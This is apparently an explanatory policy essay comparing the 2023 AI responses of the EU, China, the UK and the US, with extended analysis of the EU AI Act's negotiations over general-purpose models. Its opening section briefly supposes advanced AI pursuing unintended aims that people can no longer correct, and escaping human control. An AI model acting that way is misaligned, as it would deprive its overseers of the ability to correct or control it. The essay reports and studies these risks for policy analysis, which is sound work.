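# How the EU, China, the UK and the US responded to advanced AI in 2023, and what the differences show about earlier neglect

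## AI policy before 2023 and the events that disturbed it

AI policy is the set of laws, strategies, spending programmes and public bodies through which governments promote and control artificial intelligence. It became a separate field around 2017, when governments began to publish national AI strategies. Until the end of 2022, the European Union, China, the United Kingdom and the United States wrote about AI mostly as a contest for wealth and power or as a source of ethical problems such as biased decisions and lost privacy.

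They gave little attention to catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that advanced AI causes mass death, loss of human control or comparable harm. Someone might use a capable system to help design a pathogen, or a system might pursue aims that nobody intended and people can no longer correct. Extinction risk is the extreme form. These dangers had been discussed publicly for years. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) recounts that in 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking said full artificial intelligence could end the human race, and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book on the danger.

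In 2023 all four governments faced the same new AI systems and heard the same public warnings, but they responded quite differently. Comparing their responses is one way to examine why governments had given AI so little attention before.

### What governments wrote before 2023

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* on 20 July 2017. The State Council called AI "a new focus of international competition" and "a new engine of economic development" (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017). It wanted China to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. Ritchie and colleagues write that AlphaGo helped drive Chinese investment. AlphaGo, a program built by the British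 company DeepMind, had beaten the world champion at the board game Go.

The State Council expected AI to change employment, intrude on privacy and unsettle law and international relations, and it wanted development to stay "safe, reliable, and controllable". But it told officials to concentrate on jobs in the near term and social ethics in the long term, which left little room for catastrophic risks. It also listed "robot alienation" among the problems for international study. The phrase may refer to machines escaping human control, but the State Council did not explain it there, and two translated words are weak evidence that it had this risk in mind.

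*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) gives another reason for this narrowness. Chinese leaders at the time understood AI mainly through particular applications, such as surveillance cameras and speech recognition, and did not yet see what general-purpose text and image generators might do. Investment came well ahead of regulation, and China's share of the world's equity funding for AI start-ups rose from 11 percent in 2016 to 48 percent in 2017. Regulators drew up rules for algorithms in 2021 and 2022, mainly to control information.

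In the United States the language of competition was more military. TWZ's *U.S. 'Not Prepared To Defend Or Compete' With China On AI* (2021) reported that the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created through a defence act, issued its 756-page final report on 1 March 2021. Its chair was Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and its vice chair was Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work wrote that the country was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era" and had to win the AI competition with China. They wanted $40 billion for federal research, perhaps $35 billion for chip factories, and armed forces and intelligence agencies ready to use AI by 2025.

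Schmidt and Work feared disinformation from hostile states, automated cyberattacks, and terrorists who fit AI software to shop-bought drones. In each case the threat was an enemy using AI, and their answer was for America to have more and better AI tools. Their letter does not mention the possibility that a system's builders might lose control of it. The commission was an advisory body, so its report is better evidence of how prominent people in Washington thought than of what the White House intended. The ethical strand of American policy appeared elsewhere, most visibly in the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which the Biden administration published in October 2022. Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins (2024), in *Comparative Global AI Regulation*, describe its concerns as privacy and freedom from algorithmic discrimination.

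The European Union was the only one of the four to propose a comprehensive AI law before 2023. The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, put forward the first version of the AI Act on 21 April 2021. This *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) addressed the "risks of specific uses of AI" and sorted those uses into four levels. The Commission wanted to ban uses with unacceptable risk. High-risk uses, such as AI that serves as a safety component in machinery or medical devices, would need documentation, human oversight and a conformity check before sale. Limited-risk uses would mainly require openness, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine, and minimal-risk uses would carry no new duties.

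The design reflects the proposal's origins in single-market law. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* gives its main legal basis as Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the EU to harmonise national rules so that goods and services can circulate in a single market. Officials worried that member states would otherwise write conflicting AI laws. "Risk" meant risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, and the Commission promised to impose only the minimum requirements needed to deal with it.

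Under this scheme, a regulator asks what a system is for and then looks up the duties attached to that purpose. This works well enough for software that screens job applicants, but badly for a model that can draft a contract, debug a program or explain a chemical reaction, because the model has no single purpose. Member states had begun to discuss that gap in drafts of the Act before ChatGPT appeared. Still, the 2021 proposal was based on uses, which made it hard to identify dangers that come from a model's general abilities.

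### The British exception, and its limits

British policy before 2023 also focused mostly on growth and ethics, but British politicians and officials did discuss catastrophic risk in print, reaching different conclusions at different times.

The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence discussed superintelligent machines, which would far surpass human cognitive abilities, but its report *AI in the UK* (2018) concluded that the real risks were "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature". It listed prejudice in automated decisions, opaque systems, and the power of large companies over data. The committee judged AI-specific regulation inappropriate for the time being and thought that existing regulators could cope. The headline of UK Parliament's *UK can lead the way on ethical AI, says Lords Committee* (2018) included both of the period's main themes, leadership and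 ethics.

The peers knew of the argument that AI could be catastrophic but rejected it as out of proportion. They also recommended that Britain convene a global summit on norms for AI. Ritchie and colleagues think the 2023 Bletchley Park summit eventually fulfilled that recommendation, although by then the subject had shifted from ethics to safety.

Boris Johnson, then prime minister, used much stronger language in a 2019 speech to the United Nations. He asked whether AI would bring helpful robots to care for the old or "pink-eyed terminators sent back from the future to cull the human race", but no policy immediately followed.

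The more serious exception is the UK government's *National AI Strategy* (2021). Most of it is a plan to make Britain "a global AI superpower" with the most pro-innovation regulation in the world, but two short passages concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that could match people across most intellectual tasks. In the first, the government noted that concern about AI safety was "by no means restricted to the fringes of the field". In the second, it said it took seriously the long-term risk of non-aligned AGI, meaning AGI whose aims depart from what people want. The last of the ten actions at the end of the governance chapter is to work with national security, defence and leading researchers to "anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks".

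The Chinese plan, the American commissioners' letter and the Commission's memorandum contain nothing comparable. The British government deserves credit for this, but its commitment was modest. It wrote that its first focus was on the effects of existing systems. Its timetable put the action on catastrophic risk in the slowest group, for twelve months and beyond, and listed no funding for it, although the same document cited more than £2.3 billion of public investment in AI since 2014. In July 2022, as Ritchie and colleagues report, the government used a follow-up paper to ask regulators to concentrate on "high-risk concerns rather than hypothetical or low risks". AGI would presumably have counted as hypothetical. British officials could describe the problem by 2021, but this made little difference to what the government asked regulators to do.

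### The new systems and the terms for them

The systems that arrived in late 2022 fitted poorly into policies designed around particular uses. Earlier AI products usually did one job, such as recognising faces or recommending videos. The new systems were built on foundation models, which developers train on broad data and can then adapt to many tasks. Researchers at Stanford University coined the term in 2021, and it was the usual one in early 2023. The best-known examples are large language models, which learn by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of a word in enormous quantities of text. As its predictions improve, the model picks up grammar, facts, styles of argument and some ability to write computer code. The developer then trains it further to answer questions and follow instructions. The same model can support a homework helper, a customer-service desk and a programming tool.

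European lawmakers chose another name for roughly the same thing, the general-purpose AI model, or GPAI model. The AI Act defines this, as quoted by Chun and colleagues, as a model "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", however the provider brings it to market. The Act treats the model separately from the finished product. A chatbot is a system, with an interface and probably some filters, and the model is the trained component inside it. This distinction matters for regulation because one company often trains the model and another sells the product.

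Frontier AI, the UK government's preferred term in 2023, means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. GPT-4 was a frontier model when it was released but has long since been surpassed by more capable ones. People who worry about catastrophic risk tend to focus on frontier models because new abilities appear in them first and developers understand them least.

### From ChatGPT to the extinction statement

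On 30 November 2022, OpenAI, a company in San Francisco, released ChatGPT, a free chatbot built on a large language model. Millions of people tried it within weeks. Specialists had been familiar with similar models for some time, but now politicians, their staff and their voters could try one themselves by typing a question.

The four governments interpreted the release of ChatGPT differently. Chun and colleagues write that it caught European policymakers off guard, in the middle of negotiations over the AI Act. According to Singer and Sheehan, Beijing took it as evidence that Chinese developers had fallen behind American ones despite years of heavy investment, just after Washington had restricted exports of advanced chips to China. At first, the chatbot looked more like a lost race than a danger to China. A committee of the UK Parliament later opened an inquiry into large language models,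 partly because they had "very much entered the public consciousness" with ChatGPT.

On 14 March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model than its earlier ones. The company reported that GPT-4 scored in around the top tenth of candidates on a simulated bar exam, a figure researchers later disputed. OpenAI declined to publish the model's size or how much computation was used to train it, and no American law required the company to give a regulator this information.

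Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in the field, and Elon Musk. No leading developer announced a pause. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors replied that talk of imagined future minds distracted from the harm companies were already doing to workers and to the people whose data they used. Governments therefore heard prominent researchers disagree, within the same month, about which risks deserved attention.

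On 1 May 2023 the *New York Times* reported that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and that part of him now regretted his life's work. He was hard to dismiss as an outsider because in 2012 he and his students at the University of Toronto had built AlexNet, an image-recognition system. Its success persuaded much of the field to take up deep learning, the technique behind all the models described here.

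On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, a few prominent Chinese scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the companies then building the most capable models. The statement contained no argument and proposed no policy, which made it easy to sign. It made it difficult for any government to claim that only people on the fringe believed in the risk, though it does not establish that the risk is large.

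### What each government had done by the end of 2023

Chun and colleagues date the EU agreement and the US executive order, Singer and Sheehan date the Chinese measures, and Ritchie and colleagues describe the UK's institute and summit.

| Government | Position on 31 December 2023 |
|---|---|
| European Union | Negotiators had reached a provisional agreement on the AI Act on 9 December, with duties for general-purpose AI models. The Act was not yet law. |
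| China | Regulators had published interim measures for generative AI services in July, and the measures were in force. |
| United Kingdom | The government had set up the AI Safety Institute and hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. It had passed no law on frontier AI. |
| United States: executive | The White House had obtained voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, and President Biden had issued Executive Order 14110 in October. |
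| United States: Congress | Members had held hearings and introduced bills. Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law. |

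## Six explanations for the earlier neglect and what each predicts

An explanation of the earlier neglect should help account for both the timing and the form of what governments did in 2023, and these need different kinds of cause.

ChatGPT can explain why all four governments acted in 2023 and not in 2019, because news of it reached them at about the same time. But since they all got the same news, it cannot explain why the EU wrote duties into a law while the US collected pledges. The form of a response, meaning the kind of measure and how binding it was, must depend on something that differed between governments, such as an agency's legal mandate. But if the mandate was the same in 2021 as in 2023, it cannot by itself explain why the agency waited until 2023.

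A full account therefore has to identify both what changed over time and what differed between the four jurisdictions. Each of six common explanations supplies part of that account, and several could be true at once.

### What governments could see and whom they heard

The missing-evidence explanation, which draws on the work of the American political scientist John Kingdon, is that waiting was defensible. Until late 2022, the case for catastrophic risk rested on reasoning about machines that nobody had built. A minister with a hospital backlog to deal with had no accident or demonstration to point to, and few voters had ever raised the subject.

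In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), Kingdon described three processes that run largely independently. People come to see some condition as a problem, specialists work out proposals, and political circumstances shift with elections and the public mood. Policy changes most when the three come together in a short opening that Kingdon called a policy window. A striking event can open one, giving people who already have a proposal a chance to get it adopted. Kingdon built the theory from interviews about health and transport policy in Washington, so it may fit China less well.

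If missing evidence was the main obstacle, all four governments should have acted within months of seeing the new systems. Officials should have discussed what the models could do and adopted measures that covered general abilities as well as particular uses. They would probably have begun with testing, because a chatbot's good essays are evidence of ability but not evidence that it could cause a catastrophe. The subject of each response matters as much as its date, since ChatGPT could just as well have made a government worry about homework or propaganda. The explanation gives no reason to expect either a law or a pledge.

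Officials also learned about AI from newspapers. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of the Swedish debate, describes how, after ChatGPT's release, the media paid heavy attention to long-term risk and human extinction. It also cites earlier research finding that political elites and the leading media influence each other. Heavy coverage just before a minister's speech is therefore weak evidence that the coverage caused the speech.

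The expert access explanation is that governments may have neglected the arguments, which were in print by 2014, because the people making them had little standing with governments. The theory comes from Peter Haas's *Introduction* (1992), the opening article of a journal issue on knowledge and power. Haas defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge. Its members share values, beliefs about causes, standards for judging evidence and a policy project. Haas and his fellow contributors studied these communities in nuclear arms control, whaling and the protection of the ozone layer.

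Decision-makers turn to these networks when they are uncertain, and Haas thought that overcoming institutional habit often took a crisis or shock. The experts can then explain what causes the problem, help a state work out its interests, and draft policies. If they gain power inside the bureaucracy, their influence may outlast the crisis.

For 2023, this explanation predicts that governments would act after the warnings from Hinton and Bengio, or after private meetings with people like them, and not simply after ChatGPT's release. The governments these experts could reach should have moved furthest on catastrophic risk. The experts' own proposals should appear in official texts. Some of the experts should also get official posts, and measures should last longer where they do.

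Haas warned that when experts split into factions, politics tends to settle the matter, and AI experts were badly split. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) separates three camps: people who fear existential risk (such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), accelerationists who want faster development (such as the investor Marc Andreessen), and critical scholars (such as the Distributed AI Research Institute). These camps do not share beliefs about what causes harm, so AI experts as a whole do not fit Haas's definition, though a single camp might. It is therefore more useful to ask which camp had access to policymakers.

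Haas also described one school of thought in which leaders defer to whoever gives credible technical advice, and another in which they accept only advice that serves ends they already had. He added that leaders can use expert information to justify waiting, so a government that commissions a study may be listening or stalling. The theory also has less comparative evidence behind it than its fame suggests. In *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, Cross (2013) complained that most research had focused on groups of scientists and on single cases. The signatories of the extinction statement included company heads as well as scientists, which makes them an awkward fit for that research.

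### Rivals abroad and companies at home

Fear of falling behind could explain the neglect even if governments knew about the danger. A government may believe that AI is dangerous and prefer that everyone proceed carefully, but still refuse to be careful alone because a less careful rival would gain the markets and the weapons. Schmidt and Work came close to this view in their letter, although the danger they feared was an enemy's AI.

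Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman gave the argument a mathematical form in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each can improve its chance of winning by skimping on safety. Extra teams, greater enmity and, more surprisingly, better information about one another's abilities can all raise the danger. The model concerns development teams, but if governments behave similarly, ChatGPT should have made them less cautious, because after its release each knew more about who was ahead.

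This explanation therefore gets the timing of 2023 backwards unless something else pushed governments to act. It is better at predicting the form of their responses. The United States and China had the most to lose from coming second, so it predicts that they would avoid anything that slowed their own developers. They might regulate what the public saw while leaving research alone, or restrict exports to rivals. They would accept burdensome limits only if competitors did too. Britain and the EU had strategic ambitions of their own, so the prediction for them is less clear.

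Companies could have discouraged regulation even without a foreign rival. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that business holds a privileged position because governments depend on it for jobs and investment. Officials anticipate what companies will dislike, so a company may get its way without lobbying. Industry resistance as an explanation therefore covers both lobbying and cases where officials never proposed a rule because they expected companies to object.

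Pepper Culpepper argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that business does best when voters are paying little attention, which helps explain the timing. Before 2023 few voters cared how companies trained AI models. If Culpepper's argument applies here, public attention in 2023 should have weakened the companies' influence and allowed some binding duties. The governments that depended most on the companies should have imposed the weakest duties, and drafts should have become softer after companies saw them. The number of AI companies in a country is only a rough measure of their influence there.

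Public statements are weaker evidence here than successive drafts and private submissions, because a company can sincerely support regulation and still fight a particular clause. It may even welcome an expensive licence that smaller competitors cannot afford.

### Existing laws and limited legislatures

Officials usually handle a new problem with the laws and agencies they already have. According to theories of path dependence, this is because earlier choices make some later choices easier and others harder. A law creates trained staff, legal categories, companies that have paid to comply, and an agency whose staff want to preserve its role. Paul Pierson applied this thinking to Europe in *The Path to European Integration* (1996). He argued that member states had created European institutions for their own purposes but then found it hard to take control back, partly because so many people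 had adapted to those institutions.

On this account, governments neglected catastrophic risk because it did not fit anyone's job. Product-safety officials ask what a product is for and internet regulators ask what people will read, and neither question leads naturally to loss of human control. The account predicts that when pressure came in 2023, each government would extend the tools it had. The EU would add to its pending product law, Chinese regulators would build on their rules for algorithms and online information, British ministers would rely on existing regulators, and American agencies would use powers Congress had already given them.

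Each measure should also have been about as binding as the law or power behind it. The explanation does not show why governments acted in 2023, since the institutions already existed. A new public body with a new purpose would be evidence against it, though not strong evidence if the government built that body from an old one.

Legislative capacity is a narrower explanation. Lawmakers may worry about a risk and still pass nothing because they lack time, technical staff or votes. On votes, George Tsebelis's *Veto Players* (2002) argues that the status quo is harder to change when more actors must consent and when their views are further apart.

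If the difficulty of passing laws was the obstacle, executive branches should have acted before legislatures. Pledges, orders and guidance should have been common where new duties required a new statute. A parliament already discussing a suitable bill could have acted sooner than one without a bill. China should have acted quickly, because its ministries can issue measures without waiting for a contested vote. This explanation predicts that governments would express concern without legislating. It does not explain why most strategy papers published before 2023 left out catastrophic risk, since those papers needed no votes.

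### Why action in 2023 does not identify the earlier obstacle

Governments acted once ChatGPT appeared, but this does not prove that a lack of evidence had held them back.

Suppose, simplifying greatly, that a government acts when the pressure on it, *P*, exceeds the resistance, *R*. Neglect in 2022 then means *P* ≤ *R*, and action in 2023 means *P* > *R*. The change could have happened because pressure rose from 2 to 6 while resistance stayed at 5, or because resistance fell from 5 to 3 while pressure stayed at 4. In both cases, an observer would see the same inaction in 2022 followed by action in 2023.

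In the history with constant resistance, the obstacle remains. Any explanation of the earlier neglect must include it, because the old pressure of 2 would have been enough against a resistance of 1. So if Washington feared China as much in 2023 as in 2021 and acted anyway, that would not prove the fear had never mattered. The fear might still block a more expensive measure later. It might also have shaped what Washington did, for instance by leading officials to prefer pledges.

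Obstacles can also outlast their causes. For example, an agency that a government created for economic competition may keep its staff and habits after ministers have changed their minds about its purpose.

The six explanations can also work through one another, so evidence for one is often not evidence against another. For example, ChatGPT may have given the experts credibility, in which case the missing-evidence and expert-access explanations describe two stages of one process. David Collier's *Understanding Process Tracing* (2011) originally treated rival hypotheses as mutually exclusive, but in a 2019 addendum he endorsed later work by Sherry Zaks that allows for rivals that can both be true.

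### Looking inside each case

Collier's article describes process tracing, in which a researcher follows events inside a single case and looks for evidence that bears on particular hypotheses. Dates, drafts, minutes and participants' accounts all matter a great deal. Collier thought that comparisons between a few matched cases "urgently" needed process tracing to support causal claims.

Tests of evidence differ in how much an explanation gains or loses from them. A hoop test is one that an explanation has to pass to stay in contention. Collier illustrated it with the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which someone appears to have murdered a racehorse trainer. One suspect owned a possible weapon, which kept him under suspicion but did not prove him guilty. For expert access, a fair hoop test is whether the experts' advice reached officials before they settled the policy, because advice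 that arrived afterwards cannot have caused the decision.

By contrast, passing a smoking-gun test strongly confirms an explanation, while failing one weakens it only modestly. In the story, only a member of the trainer's household could have put the opium in the stable boy's curry, which ties the household firmly to the plot. For industry resistance, the equivalent might be an internal memo in which an official says they deleted a duty from a draft because a company objected. Few officials write such memos, so not finding one would prove little.

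Andrew Bennett, writing in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research* (2014), connected these tests to Bayesian logic, a way of updating beliefs on new evidence. For a hypothesis *H* and evidence *E*:

odds on *H* after seeing *E* = odds before × P(*E* if *H* is true) ÷ P(*E* if *H* is false)

Suppose, using invented figures, that an explanation starts with a 20 percent chance of being right, or odds of 1 to 4. If the memo has a 20 percent chance of turning up when the explanation is true and a 1 percent chance when it is false, finding it multiplies the odds by 20 and raises the probability to about 83 percent. Failing to find it lowers the probability only to about 17 percent. Suppose also that early contact with experts is 95 percent likely if the expert-access explanation is true and 50 percent likely otherwise. Finding the contact then raises the probability from 20 percent to about 32 percent,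 while establishing that there was none lowers it to about 2 percent.

Real evidence seldom comes with such figures, and how researchers classify it depends on what they already believe. In the story, police find an odd surgical knife on the dead trainer. Collier treated it as a smoking gun for a plan to harm the horse if such a knife was exceptionally unusual, but only as a hint if it was somewhat unusual. A speech in which a minister quotes Hinton is hard to classify for the same reason. It would be strong evidence if ministers quoted scientists only when scientists had persuaded them, but they also quote scientists to lend authority to decisions they have already made.

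### Can five cases support a causal claim?

The comparison has five cases and six explanations, and the cases differ in hundreds of other ways. Stanley Lieberson's *Small N's and big conclusions* raises a serious objection to studies of this kind. Lieberson criticized research that uses two methods from the philosopher John Stuart Mill. The method of agreement looks for a factor shared by all cases with the same outcome. The method of difference looks for a factor that is present in one case and absent from an otherwise similar case with a different outcome.

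Lieberson argued that researchers can draw causal conclusions from so few cases only if they assume that causes always produce their effects rather than just making them more likely, that measurements contain no errors, that each outcome has a single cause, and that causes do not interact. He thought these assumptions were normally unrealistic.

These assumptions are unrealistic here too. Deciding whether a Chinese measure counts as concern about catastrophic risk takes judgement, and with five cases one bad judgement can reverse a pattern. The distinction between timing and form also assumes an interaction, because it relies on the same shock having different effects in different institutions. Charles Ragin's teaching material at Britain's National Centre for Research Methods (NCRM) describes how cases can reach the same outcome through different combinations of conditions rather than a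 single cause. Britain and China, for example, may have acted in the same year for unrelated reasons.

Assuming that a cause always produces its effect can reverse the conclusion drawn from the same data. Sekhon, a specialist in statistical methods, gives the example of Theda Skocpol's claim that foreign threats help cause social revolutions, which Barbara Geddes criticised after collecting further cases. Sekhon finds her criticism valid if threats always have to produce revolutions, but if they only make revolutions more likely, her own data support Skocpol. Similarly, one government that feared its rivals and regulated anyway would not show that such fear has no effect.

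Mill explicitly rejected using these two methods to study society, as Kurzman (2025) points out in *The strange career of Millian methods in comparative social science*.

The best reply to Lieberson is that a single case can supply many observations. Jack Levy's *Case Studies* (2008) recounts how the psychologist Donald Campbell raised a similar objection and later withdrew it. In 1966 Campbell and Julian Stanley argued that one case, or a handful, could not separate many possible causes. By 1975 Campbell thought that a good theory about one difference between societies also implies dozens of other things about them, each of which a researcher can check. Teaching slides from MIT OpenCourseWare add that these implications may lie at several levels, so a theory about political parties can be tested on individual voters and on party organisation within districts.

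If industry resistance was a cause, for example, it should show in who met whom, which clauses changed between drafts, and whether clauses that companies ignored survived better than those they attacked. A single law may offer many such checks, which makes the comparison worth attempting, but this evidence has limits. Clauses that the same negotiators wrote in the same week are hardly independent of one another. Governments also withhold some records, and China's are especially hard to see. The five cases were not independent either, because the governments watched one another and the White House and Congress belong to the same state. Careful work inside the cases can give good reasons to believe that a cause operated in one of them, but it gives a much weaker basis for saying how often that cause operates.

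### The predictions side by side

| Explanation | Who moves, and when | Form | How binding | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing evidence | All four, within months of ChatGPT and GPT-4 | Measures on the general abilities of models, probably starting with tests | No clear prediction | Responses that cover only risks officials already recognised |
| Expert access | Governments that worried experts can reach, after contact with them | Measures that resemble the experts' proposals, with some experts in official posts | More durable where experts hold posts | Officials settle the policy before the advice reaches them |
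| Fear of falling behind | The US and China are the most reluctant, and ChatGPT makes them more so | Measures that leave training alone or hold back rivals | Weak for domestic developers unless rivals accept limits too | A leading power slows its own developers without asking the same of rivals |
| Industry resistance | Governments that depend least on AI companies, once public attention rises | Pledges, or duties that the largest companies can easily meet | Weak, and weaker still after companies see a draft | Costly duties survive determined company opposition |
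| Existing institutions | Bodies already responsible for AI, with no prediction about the date | Extensions of existing laws and powers | As binding as the law or power behind the measure | A new body with a new purpose |
| Legislative capacity | Executives first, and legislatures later unless a suitable bill is already moving | Orders, guidance, pledges and amendments to pending bills | Weak where new duties need a new statute | A divided legislature with little expertise quickly passes a new law |

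## The European Union adds general-purpose models to the AI Act

At the start of 2023, the EU's AI bill was already halfway through the legislative process. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, both had to agree on the Commission's proposal. Each drew up its own amendments. The two then settled their differences in trilogues, closed negotiations on the final text that included the Commission. Several of the drafts later became public, so readers can trace how individual duties were added, reduced or removed.

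### Drafts from before ChatGPT

The Future of Life Institute and other organisations warned during the August 2021 public consultation that the Commission's purpose-based scheme did not deal with general-purpose AI, according to Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*. Uuk works for the institute, so he is crediting his own side with foresight. But Kohn and van Neerven (2023), in the legal analysis *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?*, also date the first calls to regulate general-purpose AI to that month.

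At the end of November 2021, Slovenia, which then held the Council's six-month rotating presidency, circulated a draft with a new Article 52a. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) reproduces part of the article's recital, or explanatory passage. Under the recital, systems for tasks such as translation or question answering "should not be considered as having an intended purpose", so selling one would create no duties. Duties would begin when someone used it for a regulated purpose, such as screening job applicants. Uuk calls this draft the earliest hint that general-purpose AI might need its own treatment, which gives the draft too much credit because the treatment it proposed was an exemption.

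France reversed course after taking over the presidency in January 2022. Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022) describes the French draft of May 2022, which deleted Article 52a and added Articles 4a to 4c. Under this draft, the Act would cover general-purpose systems that customers might put to high-risk uses, and their providers would take on some of the duties for high-risk AI. France wanted to share responsibility fairly between the makers of general-purpose systems and the companies that build on them. In the second half of the year, the Czech presidency proposed that such systems meet all the high-risk requirements.

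The Council unanimously adopted its position on 6 December 2022. The position set rules for general-purpose systems in Article 4b and allowed the Commission to adjust the requirements later. ChatGPT had been public for six days. Twenty-seven governments could not have drafted and negotiated an article in that time, so they must have settled its substance before ChatGPT's release.

### Parliament puts duties on the model itself

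Parliament confirmed its position on 14 June 2023, including a new Article 28b on foundation models. The Council had based duties on the possible uses of a finished system, but Parliament placed them on the developer of the underlying model, before anyone built it into a product and regardless of its eventual use. Developers would have to look for risks in advance, test their models and document the results. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, give language bias as an example of the harms Parliament hoped to catch early. Judging by that example, Parliament had changed who would have to comply more than which harms it was concerned about.

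Uuk describes the June text as a tiered regime, but Kohn and van Neerven write that Parliament wanted the rules to cover all foundation models. The division by capability in the final Act dates from the autumn.

### Spain's plan for "very capable" models

Spain, which held the Council presidency in the second half of 2023, sent the member states' ambassadors a compromise plan on 17 October, attached to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). Under the plan, every developer of a foundation model would have to document the training process, run standard evaluations and give companies that built on the model the information they needed.

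Developers of "very capable" models would also have to set up a system for assessing and reducing risks and accept regular external red-teaming, in which outside testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. A new AI Office inside the Commission would vet the testers, send in independent auditors and, as a last resort, suspend a model. Spain proposed similar testing for products with a very wide reach, provisionally those with 10,000 business users or 45 million individual ones.

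The presidency gave a reason for the extra duties that was new to the negotiations. It wrote that some models had abilities nobody yet fully understood, and that these called for attention because of possible systemic risk, "such as risk to life or public health at large". It also mentioned mass disinformation. In the earlier Council drafts, the concern had been general-purpose systems that ended up in high-risk products, but now a model could face duties because of its own abilities.

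This raised the problem of how to recognise such a model. The presidency admitted that there were no tools yet to predict or measure the relevant capabilities, so it turned to a stand-in that researchers had suggested, the amount of computation used in training. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation on a number stored in floating-point form. For large language models, engineers commonly estimate the total as

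*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, and *D* is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in its training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Doubling the text would take it to 1.2 × 10^25.

A developer can estimate computation before training starts, but computation is a poor substitute for measuring danger because one team may get far more ability out of the same amount than another. Knowing this, the presidency described the research behind the measure as very recent and limited to language models, and proposed a presumption that could be overturned in both directions. A developer above the threshold could argue that its model was not very capable, and the AI Office could designate a model below it. The threshold was meant to catch the best models expected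 in 2024 and 2025.

After a trilogue on 24 October, agreement seemed close. Parliament had given up its demand for uniform duties, and Spain circulated a full draft on 5 November. The main disagreement was over who would set the criteria for the most powerful models. Parliament wanted them in the Act, while the Council wanted the Commission to write them within 18 months of the law taking effect.

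### France, Germany and Italy object

On 9 November the talks broke down. In a Council working group, several governments, chiefly France, Germany and Italy, opposed any rules for foundation models, and Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early. On 18 November the three governments circulated a two-page paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023).

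The governments wrote that the Act should regulate "the application of AI and not the technology as such", because the risks lay in how people used a system. On this view, the same language model might draft birthday greetings and rank asylum claims, and only the second use needs strict rules. They also opposed a two-tier approach outright, objected to putting untested norms into law, and wanted European companies to have a chance in the "global race of AI".

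Instead of legal duties, they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", building on principles the G7 countries had been drawing up. Each developer would have to publish a model card, a short document with details such as the number of parameters, intended uses, known limits and the results of bias studies and red-teaming. A governance body could check the cards, and the authorities would make suspected violations public. There would be no sanctions at first. Governments could create them after an observation period and a study of what had gone wrong, if developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules and did not correct the problem.

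Kohn and van Neerven call this a U-turn, as does *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, by the Brussels news service Agence Europe. It was one compared with October, but the three governments were also partly returning to what they had agreed before Parliament moved the duties to the model. The Council's unanimous position of December 2022 had covered general-purpose systems but not models, and the three governments still said they favoured rules for systems.

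### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and the evidence of lobbying

Two European start-ups, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had an obvious interest in the paper because they were building foundation models in competition with much larger American companies. Kohn and van Neerven write that the governments changed position under pressure from national AI companies, which feared that regulation would slow them down as they were catching up. Aleph Alpha had recently received funding commitments of $500 million. Bareis (2023), in *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act*, makes the same claim about the two companies. Neither article supports the claim with a letter, a meeting record or a passage in the governments' paper that a company had drafted.

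The most detailed case comes from Wang (2025), an undergraduate thesis at Peking University. *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI* traces the negotiations through drafts, company position papers and records of lobbying meetings. Wang argues that EU lawmakers resisted heavy lobbying by American companies until June 2023 and gave way after Mistral and Aleph Alpha got involved in the middle of the year. He thinks the smaller firms had better access to their own governments, and that officials found their information more credible because the firms seemed to share Europe's aim of technological independence. The contrast is suggestive, but the governments' interests may explain it just as well, since Paris and Berlin had their own reasons to want a European rival to OpenAI.

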